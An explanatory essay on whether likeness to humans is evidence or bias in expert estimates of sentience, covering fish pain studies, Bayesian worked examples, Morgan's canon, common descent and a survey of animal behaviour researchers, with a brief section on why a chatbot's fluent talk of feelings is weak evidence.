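# Likeness to humans and bias in expert estimates of sentience

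## What a sentience probability is and how experts are asked for one

Sentience is the capacity for feelings such as pain or pleasure. Few scientists now deny that other mammals are sentient, but they still disagree about fish, crabs, insects and, more recently, AI systems. Decisions about farming, research and law have to be made before that disagreement is settled, so specialists sometimes have to estimate the probability that a given animal can feel. Two specialists who read the same studies of a mouse and a fish might both put the mouse at 95% but differ on the fish, with one saying 60% and the other 80%. The second may know more about fish brains, or the first may find it hard to see feeling in an animal with a stiff face and no voice, whose ancestors diverged from those of humans hundreds of millions of years ago.

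The studies are consistent with both answers. Browning and Birch (2022), in *Animal sentience*, review the work on fish pain. Fish have nociceptors, receptors that respond to harmful stimuli, connected to a brain region that integrates information. After an injection of acetic acid, rainbow trout breathe faster, rub their lips on the walls and floor of the tank, eat less and take less care to avoid predators. Morphine greatly reduces these effects. Sceptics reply that fish have no neocortex, the part of the brain most closely tied to conscious experience in humans. Defenders answer that another structure could serve the same function. Most of the experiments used only a few species, mainly rainbow trout and zebrafish, so the results may not apply to sharks or lampreys.

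"Sentience" is also used more broadly to mean any subjective experience, including experiences that feel neither good nor bad. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness. Surveys variously ask about sentience, consciousness, emotion or pain, and the choice of word affects the answers. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 1,963 people in the UK, participants were more reluctant to call animals sentient than to say that animals can feel pain. Anything that feels pain is sentient by definition, so at least part of that gap must come from the wording.

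### A credence and a feature score for the same animal

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 100%. If a specialist gives a credence of 60% that a fish is sentient, the number describes the specialist's uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, not how sentient the fish is or what share of fish are sentient. Expert elicitation means asking specialists for such judgements by a set procedure.

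A feature is an observable trait, such as having pain receptors, that researchers take as evidence of sentience. Some call it a marker, proxy or indicator. A feature score is the total of the features an animal has, with or without weights.

An invented case shows how far apart the two can lie. A reviewer checks the fish against five features:

- It has pain receptors.
- It has a brain region that combines the senses.
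- Painkillers change its response to injury.
- It accepts some harm in return for a large enough reward.
- It tends its wounds.

The reviewer finds good evidence for the first four and none for wound-tending, so the fish scores 4 out of 5. If the reviewer gives trading harm against reward three times the weight of any other item, the score becomes 6 out of 7. The reviewer can reach either score without estimating how probable it is that the fish is sentient.

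The two specialists accept all of the reviewer's findings. Each has a starting credence, held before reading the studies, and must judge the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the findings are if the fish is sentient than if it is not. Suppose both set the ratio at 6. The first specialist started at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 6 gives odds of 6 to 4, or 60%. The second started at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, which become 12 to 3, or 80%. They end 20 points apart even though they agree about all the evidence. The second specialist could also have reached 80% from a start of 20%, by treating the findings as 16 times more probable if the fish is sentient. An outsider cannot tell from the final number alone which of these happened.

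Researchers' starting points differ. According to *Everything and nothing is conscious* (2026), scientists and philosophers have tended to assume that animals lack consciousness until evidence shows otherwise, but some researchers now propose assuming that animals are conscious until evidence shows they aren't.

The best-known feature list for animals comes from a framework that Jonathan Birch and colleagues proposed in 2021. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, describe its eight equally weighted criteria, four about the nervous system and four about behaviour. If reviewers have high or very high confidence that a group of animals meets at least five, this counts as strong evidence of sentience under the framework for the purposes of welfare law. Fischer and colleagues point out that no proponent has claimed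 that a pass lifts the probability above any particular value, even 50%, so meeting five of the eight criteria doesn't mean a 62.5% probability of sentience. This is partly because some of the criteria are met in cases where nearly everyone thinks feeling is absent, such as unconscious people, who still have pain receptors.

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*. They asked experts how confident they were that a chicken or an AI system has each of a long list of indicators. A statistical model then turned those answers into a probability of consciousness, using likelihood ratios that the researchers had set beforehand.

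### Four cues and two opposite errors

A cue here means a property of an animal or system that changes someone's estimate, whether or not it is evidence. The entomologist Meghan Barrett gave an example in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Meghan Barrett on upending everything you thought you knew about bugs*. As a graduate student, Barrett was sure that insects feel no pain, but had not read a single study on the subject. Barrett believed this because insects are small and nobody required ethics paperwork for them.

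Four cues have drawn most of the attention. The most general is evolutionary closeness, which researchers measure by evolutionary distance, the time since a species and humans last shared an ancestor. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (Birch, 2020) contrasts bats with bees. People readily accept that bats have experiences because they are mammals, even though most people cannot imagine what it is like to echolocate. Bees rely on the more familiar senses of sight and smell, but whether they have any experiences is seriously disputed. The comparison suggests that evolutionary closeness influences these judgements, but it does not isolate that influence. Bees also have only about a million neurons, in a very differently organised nervous system, and someone could doubt that they have experiences on those grounds alone.

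Appeal covers whatever makes people like an animal or want to protect it, such as soft fur or large eyes. Facial expressiveness is a separate cue, since an animal can have either one without the other. The remaining cue, fluent language, applies mainly to AI systems. A chatbot can produce a moving description of sadness, but its developers trained it on text by people who had felt sad, so it might well produce that description whether or not it feels anything.

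Relying on these cues can lead to two errors. Anthropomorphism is attributing human mental states to something without sufficient evidence. Anthropodenial is the primatologist Frans de Waal's term for refusing to see human-like mental states where the evidence supports them. The same habit can produce both errors. Someone who judges feeling by faces may attribute too much of it to a dog with a naturally mournful expression and too little to a trout. Whether relying on a cue is an error depends on how well it indicates sentience, which calls for a more formal test.

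### Why nobody can check the answers

In other fields, the organisers of an elicitation can check whether their experts make good estimates. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which covers the European Food Safety Authority's procedures, lists some minimum requirements. Organisers should fix an unambiguous question in advance, train the experts in judging probabilities, and give them the available evidence and time to read it. The question should be about a quantity that someone could, in principle, observe.

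Organisers can check experts' estimates by including seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will learn but the expert is not expected to know exactly. An expert who understands the subject should be able to give a narrow range that contains the true value. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, which dealt with the sources of foodborne illness, used seed questions. Some organisers also give more weight to the experts who do well on them. *A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies*, a study of COVID-19 in English primary schools, did this with school staff as the experts.

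None of this carries over to sentience. Animals cannot describe their pain as people can, as Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023) note in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*. Researchers observing an insect may be seeing only nociception, the unconscious detection and avoidance of harm. Experimenters who study pain in crustaceans have repeatedly acknowledged that they cannot prove the animals feel it, according to *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*. An organiser could write seed questions about healthy adult humans and perhaps stones, but every expert would get those right, so the results would not show how well any of them judges sentience in fish.

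A good theory of consciousness would help, but Birch argues that applying one to other animals is circular. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that a mental content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many other systems at once. The evidence for it comes from people who can report what they experience. To apply it to a bee, a researcher must decide how much of the human broadcasting network an animal can lack and still be conscious. To decide that, the researcher would already need to know which animals are conscious, which is what the theory was supposed to establish.

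### Three indirect tests

With no answer key, researchers look for signs of bias in how the judgements come about.

Researchers can ask experts what influenced their answers, and then ask what they think is required. In *Animal emotions and consciousness*, Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024) asked 100 animal behaviour researchers to rate how important a trait such as facial expression had been to their answers and, separately, how necessary it is for having emotions. A mismatch can show that experts rely on a trait they don't consider necessary. They may still be right to rely on it, because a trait can be good evidence of emotions without being required for them. The method also depends on experts knowing their own reasons, which they may not.

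Experiments avoid that dependence. A researcher can write one description of an injured animal's behaviour, attach an appealing photograph to half the copies and an unappealing one to the rest, and hand them out at random. If the ratings differ by more than chance would allow, the photograph caused the difference. Such an experiment can show that a cue changes people's judgements, but not that the change is a mistake, since the cue may carry information about sentience. Another limit is that members of the public are much easier to recruit than specialists, who may react differently.

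The remaining approach is to compare specialists' credences with feature scores across a range of animals. If crabs and bees had equal scores but specialists gave crabs far higher credences, something other than the listed features would be influencing the credences. The comparison could not show whether this influence was bias or sound knowledge that the list leaves out.

### Credences, ratings and categories

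The four members of Rethink Priorities' invertebrate team spent about a year reviewing evidence on 53 features in 18 groups of organisms. They could not agree on whether to publish probabilities, and in the end each wrote a separate opinion. On fruit flies, Peter Hurford gave a credence of 30%. His credence before the project, reconstructed later, was 10%. Marcus Davis gave a range from 5% to 50%. Daniela Waldhorn thought the field too immature for numbers and chose "probably yes", the second highest of six categories. Jason Schukraft declined to publish any estimate, partly because he worried that readers would copy the numbers into spreadsheets without the caveats. Hurford also listed intuitions from evolutionary distance among his reasons for remaining doubtful about invertebrates, the kind of cue that people who give credences rarely name so openly.

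These answers are hard to compare. A credence has a fixed meaning, and others can use it in calculations. Categories have an order, but Waldhorn warned that the steps between neighbouring ones need not be equal. Numerical ratings, say from 1 to 5, have the same weakness, because a 4 need not mean twice as much as a 2. Many ratings also measure something other than the probability of sentience, such as how much an animal feels or how confident the respondent is.

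Another difficulty is that answers to Zipple and colleagues' survey may mix up how many animals a respondent thinks have emotions with how confident the respondent is that they do. Respondents could say that "most" members of a group, such as birds or fish, have emotions. A researcher who is certain that three-quarters of fish species have emotions could choose that answer. A researcher who thinks that either all fish have emotions or none do, and leans towards all, could perhaps choose it too.

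A percentage from an opinion poll measures how many people hold a view, not how likely they think it is to be true. In the UK survey, 83% of participants agreed that lobsters can feel pain, and the figure would be the same whether those who agreed were nearly certain or only just persuaded. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 82% rejected or leaned against the view that the AI systems of the time were conscious. A philosopher who leans against a view may still give it a credence of 40%.

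Experts often prefer words to numbers. The declaration on animal consciousness that a group of biologists and philosophers signed in 2024, quoted in Nautilus, finds "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. Someone who put the probability at 95% for lizards and 10% for insects could agree with that statement. *Feeder Insects*, on the ethics of feeding live insects to zoo animals, argues for staying vague because, for many practical purposes, it is enough to ask whether the probability is negligible and whether it is higher or lower than the probability for the predator.

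Few people with relevant expertise have given numerical credences about animals. Schukraft wrote that scientists do not publish such figures. Luke Muehlhauser's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gives only his own probabilities. Davis and Hurford both said they were not experts when they gave theirs. Shiller and colleagues had only two complete expert surveys for chickens, and the questions were about indicators. Most of the evidence on cues consists of ratings and categories, and much of it comes from the public. It can show that judgements fall as animals become less like humans, but it can seldom show by how many percentage points an expert's credence would fall.

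## When likeness to humans is evidence and when it is bias

Giving a lower probability of sentience to animals that are less like humans is not in itself a mistake. Hardly anyone would give a chimpanzee and a sponge the same probability, and most of the reasons for separating them concern how much each has in common with people. The disagreement is over how much weight to give likeness, and whether it adds any evidence once a specialist knows about an animal's nerves and behaviour.

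### The argument from analogy

Humans are the only confirmed case of sentience, so arguments about other species usually start from them. A person with a cut hand cries out, pulls away and later tends the wound. An injured dog does much the same. The person also feels pain, so the dog probably does too. Schukraft sets out the general form of this argument in an essay for Rethink Priorities, but thinks it is weak on its own. Arguments of this kind get stronger as the number of known cases grows, and each person has direct knowledge of only their own case.

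Schukraft turns instead to inference to the best explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, this is arguably the most common answer among philosophers to how we know that other people have minds. On this view, we may accept the explanation that best fits someone's behaviour unless we discover something that undermines it, called a defeater. For example, if surgeons found crude devices in other people's heads receiving signals from a robotics factory, we could no longer explain those people's cries by pain.

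*Why is animal consciousness controversial?* (Birch, 2025) extends the inference to animals in a dialogue between three characters. One argues that a feeling of excitement explains a dog's behaviour when it chases a ball much better than an unfelt counterpart would, because the unfelt counterpart implies a difference between dogs and people that nobody has any reason to believe in. A sceptical character answers that science, unlike everyday life, requires researchers to show independently that a cause exists and can produce the effect before they cite it, and that nobody has shown this for conscious states. The reply is that people know from their own case that feelings affect what they do. The dispute then depends largely on whether science should admit first-person evidence, and consciousness researchers disagree about that.

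In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, Sober (2000) answers the complaint about having only one case by arguing that what matters is whether there is some reason to expect the cases to match. If the contents of two urns of coloured balls are unrelated, a thousand balls from one reveal nothing about the other, but if the contents are correlated, even a small sample is informative. Similarly, people who own a purple bow tie have no reason to think that their neighbours own one, while people who have a navel have an excellent reason to think that their neighbours do, although the sample size is the same. For humans and other animals, Sober finds the reason to expect a match in common ancestry.

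### The argument from common descent

Suppose that humans and chimpanzees both show some behaviour, which a mental state, M, produces in humans but another internal mechanism, A, could also produce. Suppose also that their remote ancestors had neither mechanism and did not show the behaviour. If chimpanzees have M, it could have arisen once, in a common ancestor, and both species could have inherited it. If chimpanzees have A instead, at least two evolutionary changes must have occurred. Biologists who reconstruct family trees prefer the hypothesis that requires the fewest changes, a principle called cladistic parsimony. They use it, for example, to infer that the common ancestor of all living birds had wings.

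de Waal (1997), in *Are we in anthropodenial?*, the article that introduced the word, applied this reasoning to a gorilla named Binti Jua. A three-year-old boy had fallen 20 feet into the primate exhibit at Brookfield Zoo in Chicago. Binti Jua picked him up, cradled him, patted his back and carried him to a doorway. Some scientists put this down to a confused maternal instinct, noting that people had raised her and had used a stuffed animal to teach her to care for young. De Waal replied that nobody would raise such doubts about a person who rescued an injured dog, whatever that person's upbringing. Sceptics usually appeal to parsimony when they deny sympathy to apes, but de Waal thought parsimony counted against them, since they have to assume a large mental gap between two species that are separated by a small evolutionary distance.

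A hypothesis with fewer changes is not automatically more probable. Sober's answer is that parsimony matters here only because, under certain conditions, it goes along with likelihood. Descendants must tend to resemble their ancestors, at least in the sense that a trait is more probable in a descendant if the ancestor had it. No outcome can be certain or impossible. And lineages must evolve independently after they separate. If those conditions hold, then

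Pr(humans have M, if chimpanzees have M) > Pr(humans have M, if chimpanzees have A).

The fact that humans have M therefore supports the hypothesis that chimpanzees have it as well.

The same analysis explains why a behaviour usually counts for more in a near relative. The correlation between two species is the product of the strengths of the links that join them through their common ancestor. In an invented example, the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees has a link of strength 0.9 to each species, so the correlation between them is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The path from humans to trout runs back to a much older ancestor. If the link from that ancestor to the human-chimpanzee ancestor is 0.6, and the link from it to trout is 0.54, the correlation between humans and trout is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.54, or about 0.29. Sober points out that near relatives need not be the better guide. They are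 if a given change is equally probable in all the branches that exist at the same time, but a trait may have changed unusually fast in one of them.

The parsimony argument shows which way the evidence points, but not how strong it is. Sober (2026), in *Ockham’s Razor*, gives the example of chimpanzees comforting their young. Humans do this out of empathy, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees feel empathy too, but not necessarily very likely. The argument also needs a shared behaviour to explain. If chimpanzees do nothing that requires the ability to think about other minds, parsimony gives no reason to credit them with that ability or to deny it.

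Arndt, van der Staay and Goerlich (2024), in *Near and Dear?*, suggest that researchers need not establish sentience separately for every species in a closely related group if they have enough evidence for one of them. What matters then is how closely a species is related to the nearest well-studied one, and most fish are much closer to such a species than to humans. This works only within closely related groups, so findings about trout are a poor guide to sharks. DeGrazia (2020), in *Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests and Moral Status*, reports that sharks appear to have no nociceptors and can go on feeding while other sharks tear them to pieces.

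### Where likeness misleads

Separate lineages sometimes evolve the same trait, which biologists call convergent evolution. For example, wings evolved independently in birds and bats, as did eyes with a lens in octopuses and vertebrates. If sentience has also evolved more than once, an animal's evolutionary distance from humans is poor evidence that it isn't sentient. In *Animal Evolution and Subjective Experience*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) asks whether the features that seem to matter for experience evolved once or many times, and whether they tend to occur together.

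DeGrazia discusses an argument by the physiologist Michel Cabanac and colleagues that consciousness first evolved in early amniotes, the group that now includes reptiles, birds and mammals. In their experiments, reptiles learned to avoid a pleasant-tasting food after it had given them indigestion, but amphibians did not. They also cite findings that handling causes physiological signs of stress in reptiles but not in amphibians or fish. They conclude that amphibians, fish and invertebrates are not conscious. DeGrazia points out that this conclusion assumes consciousness evolved only once. Even if Cabanac and colleagues are right about amniotes, their account doesn't show whether octopuses, which are on a separate branch, evolved consciousness independently.

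Convergence also weakens arguments that distantly related animals are sentient. The argument from common descent works only if both species inherited the behaviour. If the species between them on the evolutionary tree lack it, it probably evolved twice, and supposing that a different mechanism produces it in each species requires no extra evolutionary change. Sober's example is the "slave-making" of some ants, which can be explained without attributing the motives of human slave-owners to them. Common descent would therefore not support the claim that an octopus is sentient because it nursed an injured arm, and researchers would have to assess the behaviour without that argument. Parsimony is also neutral about whether two species share a mental state if they turn out to use different neural machinery for the same behaviour.

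Because humans are the only confirmed case of sentience, it is also hard to say which human traits an animal could lack and still be sentient. The same problem arises in applying theories of consciousness to bees. Birch examines a rule that the philosopher Michael Tye proposed to get round it. Anyone who sees an animal respond to injury as humans do may infer the same cause, pain, unless there is a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt that the cause is the same. Without the clause about defeaters, the rule would attribute pain far too readily, since even a rat's spinal cord can learn to avoid harm after experimenters have disconnected it from the brain, and so can a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons. But applying the clause requires deciding which differences from humans count as defeaters.

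Tye argues that lacking a cortex is not a good reason to doubt that an animal is sentient. He points to children born with severe cortical damage who, according to their carers, recognise people and respond to them with emotion. Critics answer that many of these children have some cortex left. Insects are a harder case because their brains differ from human brains throughout, and Birch sees no principled way to dismiss such differences without a theory of what consciousness requires.

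Behaviour that looks human can also mislead people about the mental state behind it. De Waal explains that rhesus monkeys bare their teeth when another animal intimidates them, though a visitor to a monkey house might take the grin for delight. The loud grunts of a chimpanzee running towards another may sound aggressive but are often a greeting. Birch's sceptical character adds that people readily see intentions in a moving triangle on a screen, and that some complex behaviour needs no conscious perception even in humans. In blindsight, people with damage to the primary visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of the visual field but can still use information from it. One patient who said he was blind across his whole visual field walked down a long corridor and avoided every barrier in it.

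### Morgan's canon and the replies to it

In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, known as Morgan's canon, that researchers should never explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Morgan's dog had learned to open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. It had first lifted the latch by accident and then learned to repeat the movement, though an observer might have thought it understood how latches work. Researchers who apply the canon to pain will say that an animal has only nociception, without felt pain, whenever nociception alone could produce the behaviour.

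Morgan's canon reduces the risk of anthropomorphism, but Sober does not think this justifies it. A rule that told researchers to assume human-like minds would reduce the risk of anthropodenial, and nobody would accept that as sufficient reason to adopt it. According to Halina's *Morgan's Canon* (2026), most researchers now treat the canon as a form of parsimony. But simplicity can be counted in several ways, which can give opposite answers. Attributing only simple learning to a chimpanzee keeps the number of mental processes low, but may require more evolutionary changes than attributing the human process to it. Morgan himself did not regard the canon as a rule of simplicity. He thought the simplest explanation of an animal's behaviour was usually that its mind was like a human's, and that researchers needed the canon to resist this explanation. He did not dismiss small animals, and *Morgan's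 ghosts*, a 2025 commentary, recalls how he marvelled at a digger wasp that used a pebble as a hammer.

In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) find a better argument for the canon in Morgan's view of evolution, though they do not endorse the canon itself. Morgan assumed that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. On those assumptions, behaviour that the lower faculty can already produce is not evidence of the advantage that would have made the higher one evolve.

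Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan’s Canon*, finds several versions of the rule in use. Behaviourists took it as a ban on all mental explanations. Some researchers now adopt the lower explanation by default, while others withhold the higher one until they have eliminated its rivals. Fitzpatrick objects that evidence favouring neither explanation gives no reason to adopt the lower one, and that withholding judgement only from higher explanations guards against overestimating animals’ minds but not against underestimating them. Fitzpatrick instead proposes "Evidentialism", under which researchers should endorse an explanation, higher or lower, only if the evidence supports it better than the alternatives. Karl von Frisch took decades to show that honeybees tell each other where food is by dancing. Throughout that time a lower explanation was available, that the bees followed the scent of returning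 foragers, and Fitzpatrick suspects that a strict follower of the canon would have accepted it and stopped looking.

Defenders of the canon reply that simple processes are more common in nature, so a researcher should think them more probable from the start. Fitzpatrick accepts this for particular species. Thinking about one's own thoughts is probably too much for a fruit fly's brain, but it is less improbable in a close relative of a species known to do it. So relatedness can properly affect a starting credence, but a rule that applies the same default to flies and apes ignores relatedness.

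Some of this quarrel disappears when researchers give credences, because they don't have to accept or reject a hypothesis. A specialist who has no reason to think felt pain more likely than mere nociception can start at 50% and adjust for the evidence. Researchers still have to decide whether likeness to humans should be part of that adjustment.

### A test for bias

A cue biases a credence when it still moves the estimate after the relevant evidence is fixed and no argument shows that it adds information. In odds form, the correct update is:

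posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the features × likelihood ratio of the cue, given the features

The important term is the last one, which is how many times more common the cue is among sentient animals with the features than among non-sentient animals with the same features. If the cue is equally common in both groups, this ratio is 1 and the cue should not change the estimate. Arguing that the cue adds information therefore means arguing that the ratio differs from 1.

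In a hypothetical case, a specialist starts with odds of 1 to 1, or 50%, that a newly discovered mammal is sentient. The mammal has a set of features with a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. The specialist then notices how much the animal resembles a human and multiplies by another 4, which raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. If likeness is informative only because human-like animals tend to have those features, the specialist has counted the same evidence twice, and the estimate should have stayed at 80%.

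It is easier to see why with a count of species. Imagine 200 of them, half sentient and half not, divided as follows:

| | Sentient | Not sentient | Share sentient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like, with the features | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| Unlike humans, with the features | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Human-like, without the features | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| Unlike humans, without the features | 16 | 64 | 20% |

Someone who knew only that a species was human-like should put the probability that it is sentient at 68%, because 68 of the 100 human-like species are sentient. For a species unlike humans, the probability would be 32%. Likeness to humans is therefore evidence of sentience in this imaginary world. But once someone knows that a species has the features, the probability is 80% whether or not it is human-like.

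The specialist makes the opposite mistake with the fish in the second row. The fish has the same features as the mammal, so the specialist should again estimate 80%. Instead, the specialist divides the odds by 4 because the fish is distant from humans, returning the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. That distance was a reason to expect the fish to lack the features, but the specialist already knows it has them. Together, the two errors put the mammal 44 percentage points above the fish on identical evidence.

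A subtler form of the mistake is probably easier to make, because each step looks reasonable. The specialist may lower the starting credence for the fish to 32% because it is unlike humans, which Fitzpatrick would allow, and then multiply the odds by the usual ratio of 4 to get 65%. But that ratio is too low for species unlike humans. Among them, half of the sentient species have the features and only 4 of the 68 non-sentient ones do, which gives a ratio of 8.5. Starting from 32% and multiplying the odds by 8.5 gives 80%, the same answer as before. A specialist who starts low because an animal is unlike humans should therefore give more weight to finding the features in it.

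Real likeness may be stronger evidence than this example assumes, because of common descent. If a mammal and a fish both tend their wounds, and the mammal is more likely to have inherited the human mechanism for doing so, then the same behaviour is stronger evidence in the mammal. Suppose this raises the ratio for the mammal's features from 4 to 6. The estimate is then 86% for the mammal and 80% for the fish, and the difference is not bias. A researcher could defend the 6 points by naming something unobserved that closeness to humans predicts, in this case the mechanism. The adjustment should shrink as researchers study the mechanism directly, and disappear if they find that the two species use different mechanisms.

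The weak point of the test is the phrase "relevant evidence". Someone who assigns a low credence to fish sentience can always say that the distance between fish and humans reflects differences missing from the list of features. That may be true, but it is an argument only if the person names a difference and explains why it matters. The claim that fish aren't sentient because they lack a neocortex is such an argument, whether or not it succeeds. DeGrazia remarks that reptiles and amphibians tend to seem more alien than birds and mammals, but that this impression is not a reliable basis for denying that they have mental states.

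Arndt and colleagues show how easily evidence and bias can mix. They think it very likely that species far from humans either lack the capacity for emotion or have a kind that current methods cannot detect, and they give growing biological dissimilarity as the reason. If the animals lack something that emotion requires, credence in their sentience should fall, but if the methods don't work on them, a negative result is weak evidence and the credence should change little. They also suggest that researchers may have neglected these species because of a bias towards familiar animals and disgust at invertebrates.

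Missing features need the same care. Branding explains in *Can a marker approach exclude?* that researchers disagree about whether an animal that lacks the usual markers is probably not conscious. The likelihood ratio helps to show when a missing feature is evidence against sentience. An insect's hard exoskeleton prevents it from grimacing whether or not it feels pain, so Schukraft doesn't count its unmoving face as evidence against pain. In other cases, nobody has looked for the feature. DeGrazia knew of no evidence either way on whether birds will put up with harm to get something they need. He also suspects that the evidence may seem stronger for fish than for amphibians only because people eat fish and have studied them more. A reviewer who records untested features as absent will give lower scores to the animals that interest people least.

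### What the test implies for each cue

Evolutionary closeness has the strongest case of the four for counting as evidence, because there is a worked-out argument that it adds information. The case is strongest when two species have inherited the same behaviour and nobody knows the mechanism behind it. Muehlhauser used evolutionary distance as an input to his probabilities, and Shiller and colleagues included biological similarity in their Digital Consciousness Model. Neither choice is a mistake unless the same likeness is also counted through the features. Evolutionary distance is much weaker as evidence that a species lacks sentience, because sentience may have evolved more than once.

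An animal's appeal usually gives a specialist no further evidence about whether it is sentient. Soft fur indicates that an animal is a mammal, which is useful to someone who knows nothing else about it, but a specialist who has been told the species learns nothing more from the fur. If two closely related species have the same nervous system and behave in the same way, a specialist who gives a higher credence to the one with larger eyes would have to explain why larger eyes are evidence of feeling, and there is no obvious explanation.

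Whether a facial expression counts as evidence of sentience depends on whether it is a response to something. A grimace that appears after an injury and fades with a painkiller counts like any other response, and it is better evidence in a mammal that inherited the relevant muscles and nerves from ancestors it shares with humans. The permanent set of a dog's face shouldn't count, because it is not a response. The rhesus monkey's grin is a response, but observers have to learn what it means in that species before they can use it as evidence. If an animal cannot move its face, its lack of expression is not evidence for or against sentience.

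Among humans, what people say about their feelings is some of the best evidence there is. It is much weaker evidence in a chatbot, which would probably describe sadness whether or not it felt any, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Common descent cannot raise this ratio because, as Sober notes, humans share no ancestors with computers and have built them to behave in particular ways. Anyone who thinks an AI system is sentient needs some other argument, perhaps about how it works inside. If fluent language has a ratio close to 1, clumsy language does too, so bad writing should not lower anyone's credence that a system is sentient.

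## Evolutionary distance and researchers' judgements of animals

When the philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote about the experience of other animals in 1974, he chose bats rather than wasps or flounders because he thought people gradually lose faith that animals have any experience at all as one moves down the evolutionary tree. Zipple and colleagues quote his remark at the start of their survey of animal behaviour researchers, whose answers show much the same decline. The respondents chose categories and rated their confidence rather than giving credences.

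### A survey of 100 animal behaviour researchers

The team emailed administrators in every department on the US News and World Report lists of the best graduate programmes in fields such as behavioural neuroscience and evolutionary biology, and asked them to pass the survey on. They also advertised it on Twitter. They kept only scientists and students who finished the survey and said that most or all humans display emotions. The question about humans was a basic check that people were answering carefully. Of the 100 who remained, 45 were graduate students, 20 were postdoctoral researchers and most of the others were faculty. Many studied birds or mammals, but only 16 studied insects, 15 studied fish, and 2 studied octopuses or their relatives.

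Respondents judged how many members of each taxon have emotional responses that shape their behaviour. The questionnaire, which Zipple and colleagues printed in full with an early version of the paper, had four possible answers: no members, some, most, and all or nearly all. It had no "don't know" option. Respondents also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 ("not at all confident") to 5 ("certain"). The last column of the table covers only people who rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

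| Taxon | Share ascribing emotions to most or all members | Mean confidence | Same share, confident respondents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-human primates | 98% | 4.5 | not given |
| Other mammals | 89% | 4.2 | 96% |
| Birds | 78% | 3.7 | 95% |
| Octopuses, squids and cuttlefish | 72% | 3.2 | 95% |
| Fish | 53% | 2.9 | 81% |
| Amphibians and reptiles | 49% | 2.8 | 85% |
| Insects | 25% | 2.5 | 45% |
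| Other invertebrates | 21% | 2.4 | 38% |

Few respondents ruled out emotions in a whole taxon. Even for insects, 67% thought at least some species have them. With only 100 respondents, chance could move a figure near 50% by about 10 points either way, so the survey can't show that researchers are more inclined to attribute emotions to fish than to amphibians and reptiles.

Zipple and colleagues describe cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses, squids and cuttlefish) as the single exception to a steady decline with distance from humans. Reptiles look like a partial exception too. Birds descend from reptiles, so both groups share the same last common ancestor with humans and are equally distant from us, but birds are 29 points ahead of the category that contains reptiles. That category also includes amphibians, which are more distant, so there is no way to tell how respondents would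 have judged reptiles alone.

The team left "emotion" undefined because they wanted respondents' own definitions. Of the 81 people who supplied one, 56% mentioned subjective experience or something similar. Others may have meant a state that drives behaviour whether or not the animal feels anything, and an animal could have emotions in that sense without being sentient. However, respondents who mentioned experience ascribed emotions about as widely as those who did not.

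The researchers did define consciousness, as being aware of one's own existence. This is much narrower than sentience, since an animal could be in pain without being aware that it exists. The share of respondents who ascribed consciousness to most or all members of a group was 92% for other primates, 73% for other mammals, 64% for cephalopods and 61% for birds. About half (51%) thought that at least some insects are conscious.

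Respondents ascribed emotions more widely than consciousness, although 65% called consciousness at least somewhat necessary for emotions. Zipple and colleagues suggest that self-awareness may have been a more demanding standard than whatever respondents meant by emotion, but they draw no strong conclusion from the difference. The emotion figures are more useful than the consciousness figures for the question of sentience.

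### Traits that matter and traits that are necessary

Respondents then rated how important several traits were to these answers and how necessary each trait is for emotions. The table combines "somewhat" with "very" important, and "somewhat necessary" with "essential".

| Trait | Important to the answers | Necessary for emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary closeness to humans | 68% | 19% |
| Facial expressions | 51% | 9% |
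| Use of language | 44% | 15% |
| Domestication | 25% | 6% |
| Group living | 60% | 34% |
| Being highly social | 67% | 46% |
| Advanced cognitive abilities | 87% | 64% |
| Consciousness | 75% | 65% |

81% of respondents called closeness to humans not at all necessary for emotions, but 68% said it had influenced them. These figures total 149%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 49 of the 100 respondents held both positions. The same calculation gives minimums of 42 for facial expressions, 29 for language and 19 for domestication.

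Zipple and colleagues treat such pairs of answers as logically inconsistent and as a sign of bias. But a trait can be useful evidence without being necessary. Suppose that 60% of species with emotions have a certain trait, as do 20% of species without emotions. The trait is not necessary, because 40% of species with emotions lack it, but finding it in a new species should still triple the odds that the species has emotions. A necessary trait can also be worthless as evidence. For example, all animals with emotions are made of cells, but so are all animals without them. A respondent who calls closeness to humans important but unnecessary may therefore be reasoning correctly, and the argument from common descent gives a reason to think that closeness carries some information.

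Other features of the survey also make the mismatch hard to interpret. Importance exceeded necessity for almost every trait, including advanced cognitive abilities, as one would expect if respondents thought a trait could be informative without being necessary. Consciousness was the only trait without a statistically significant gap. The list of taxa also included humans, so respondents who called language important may have been thinking of what people say about their own feelings. The importance ratings also do not measure how much a trait changed anyone's answer.

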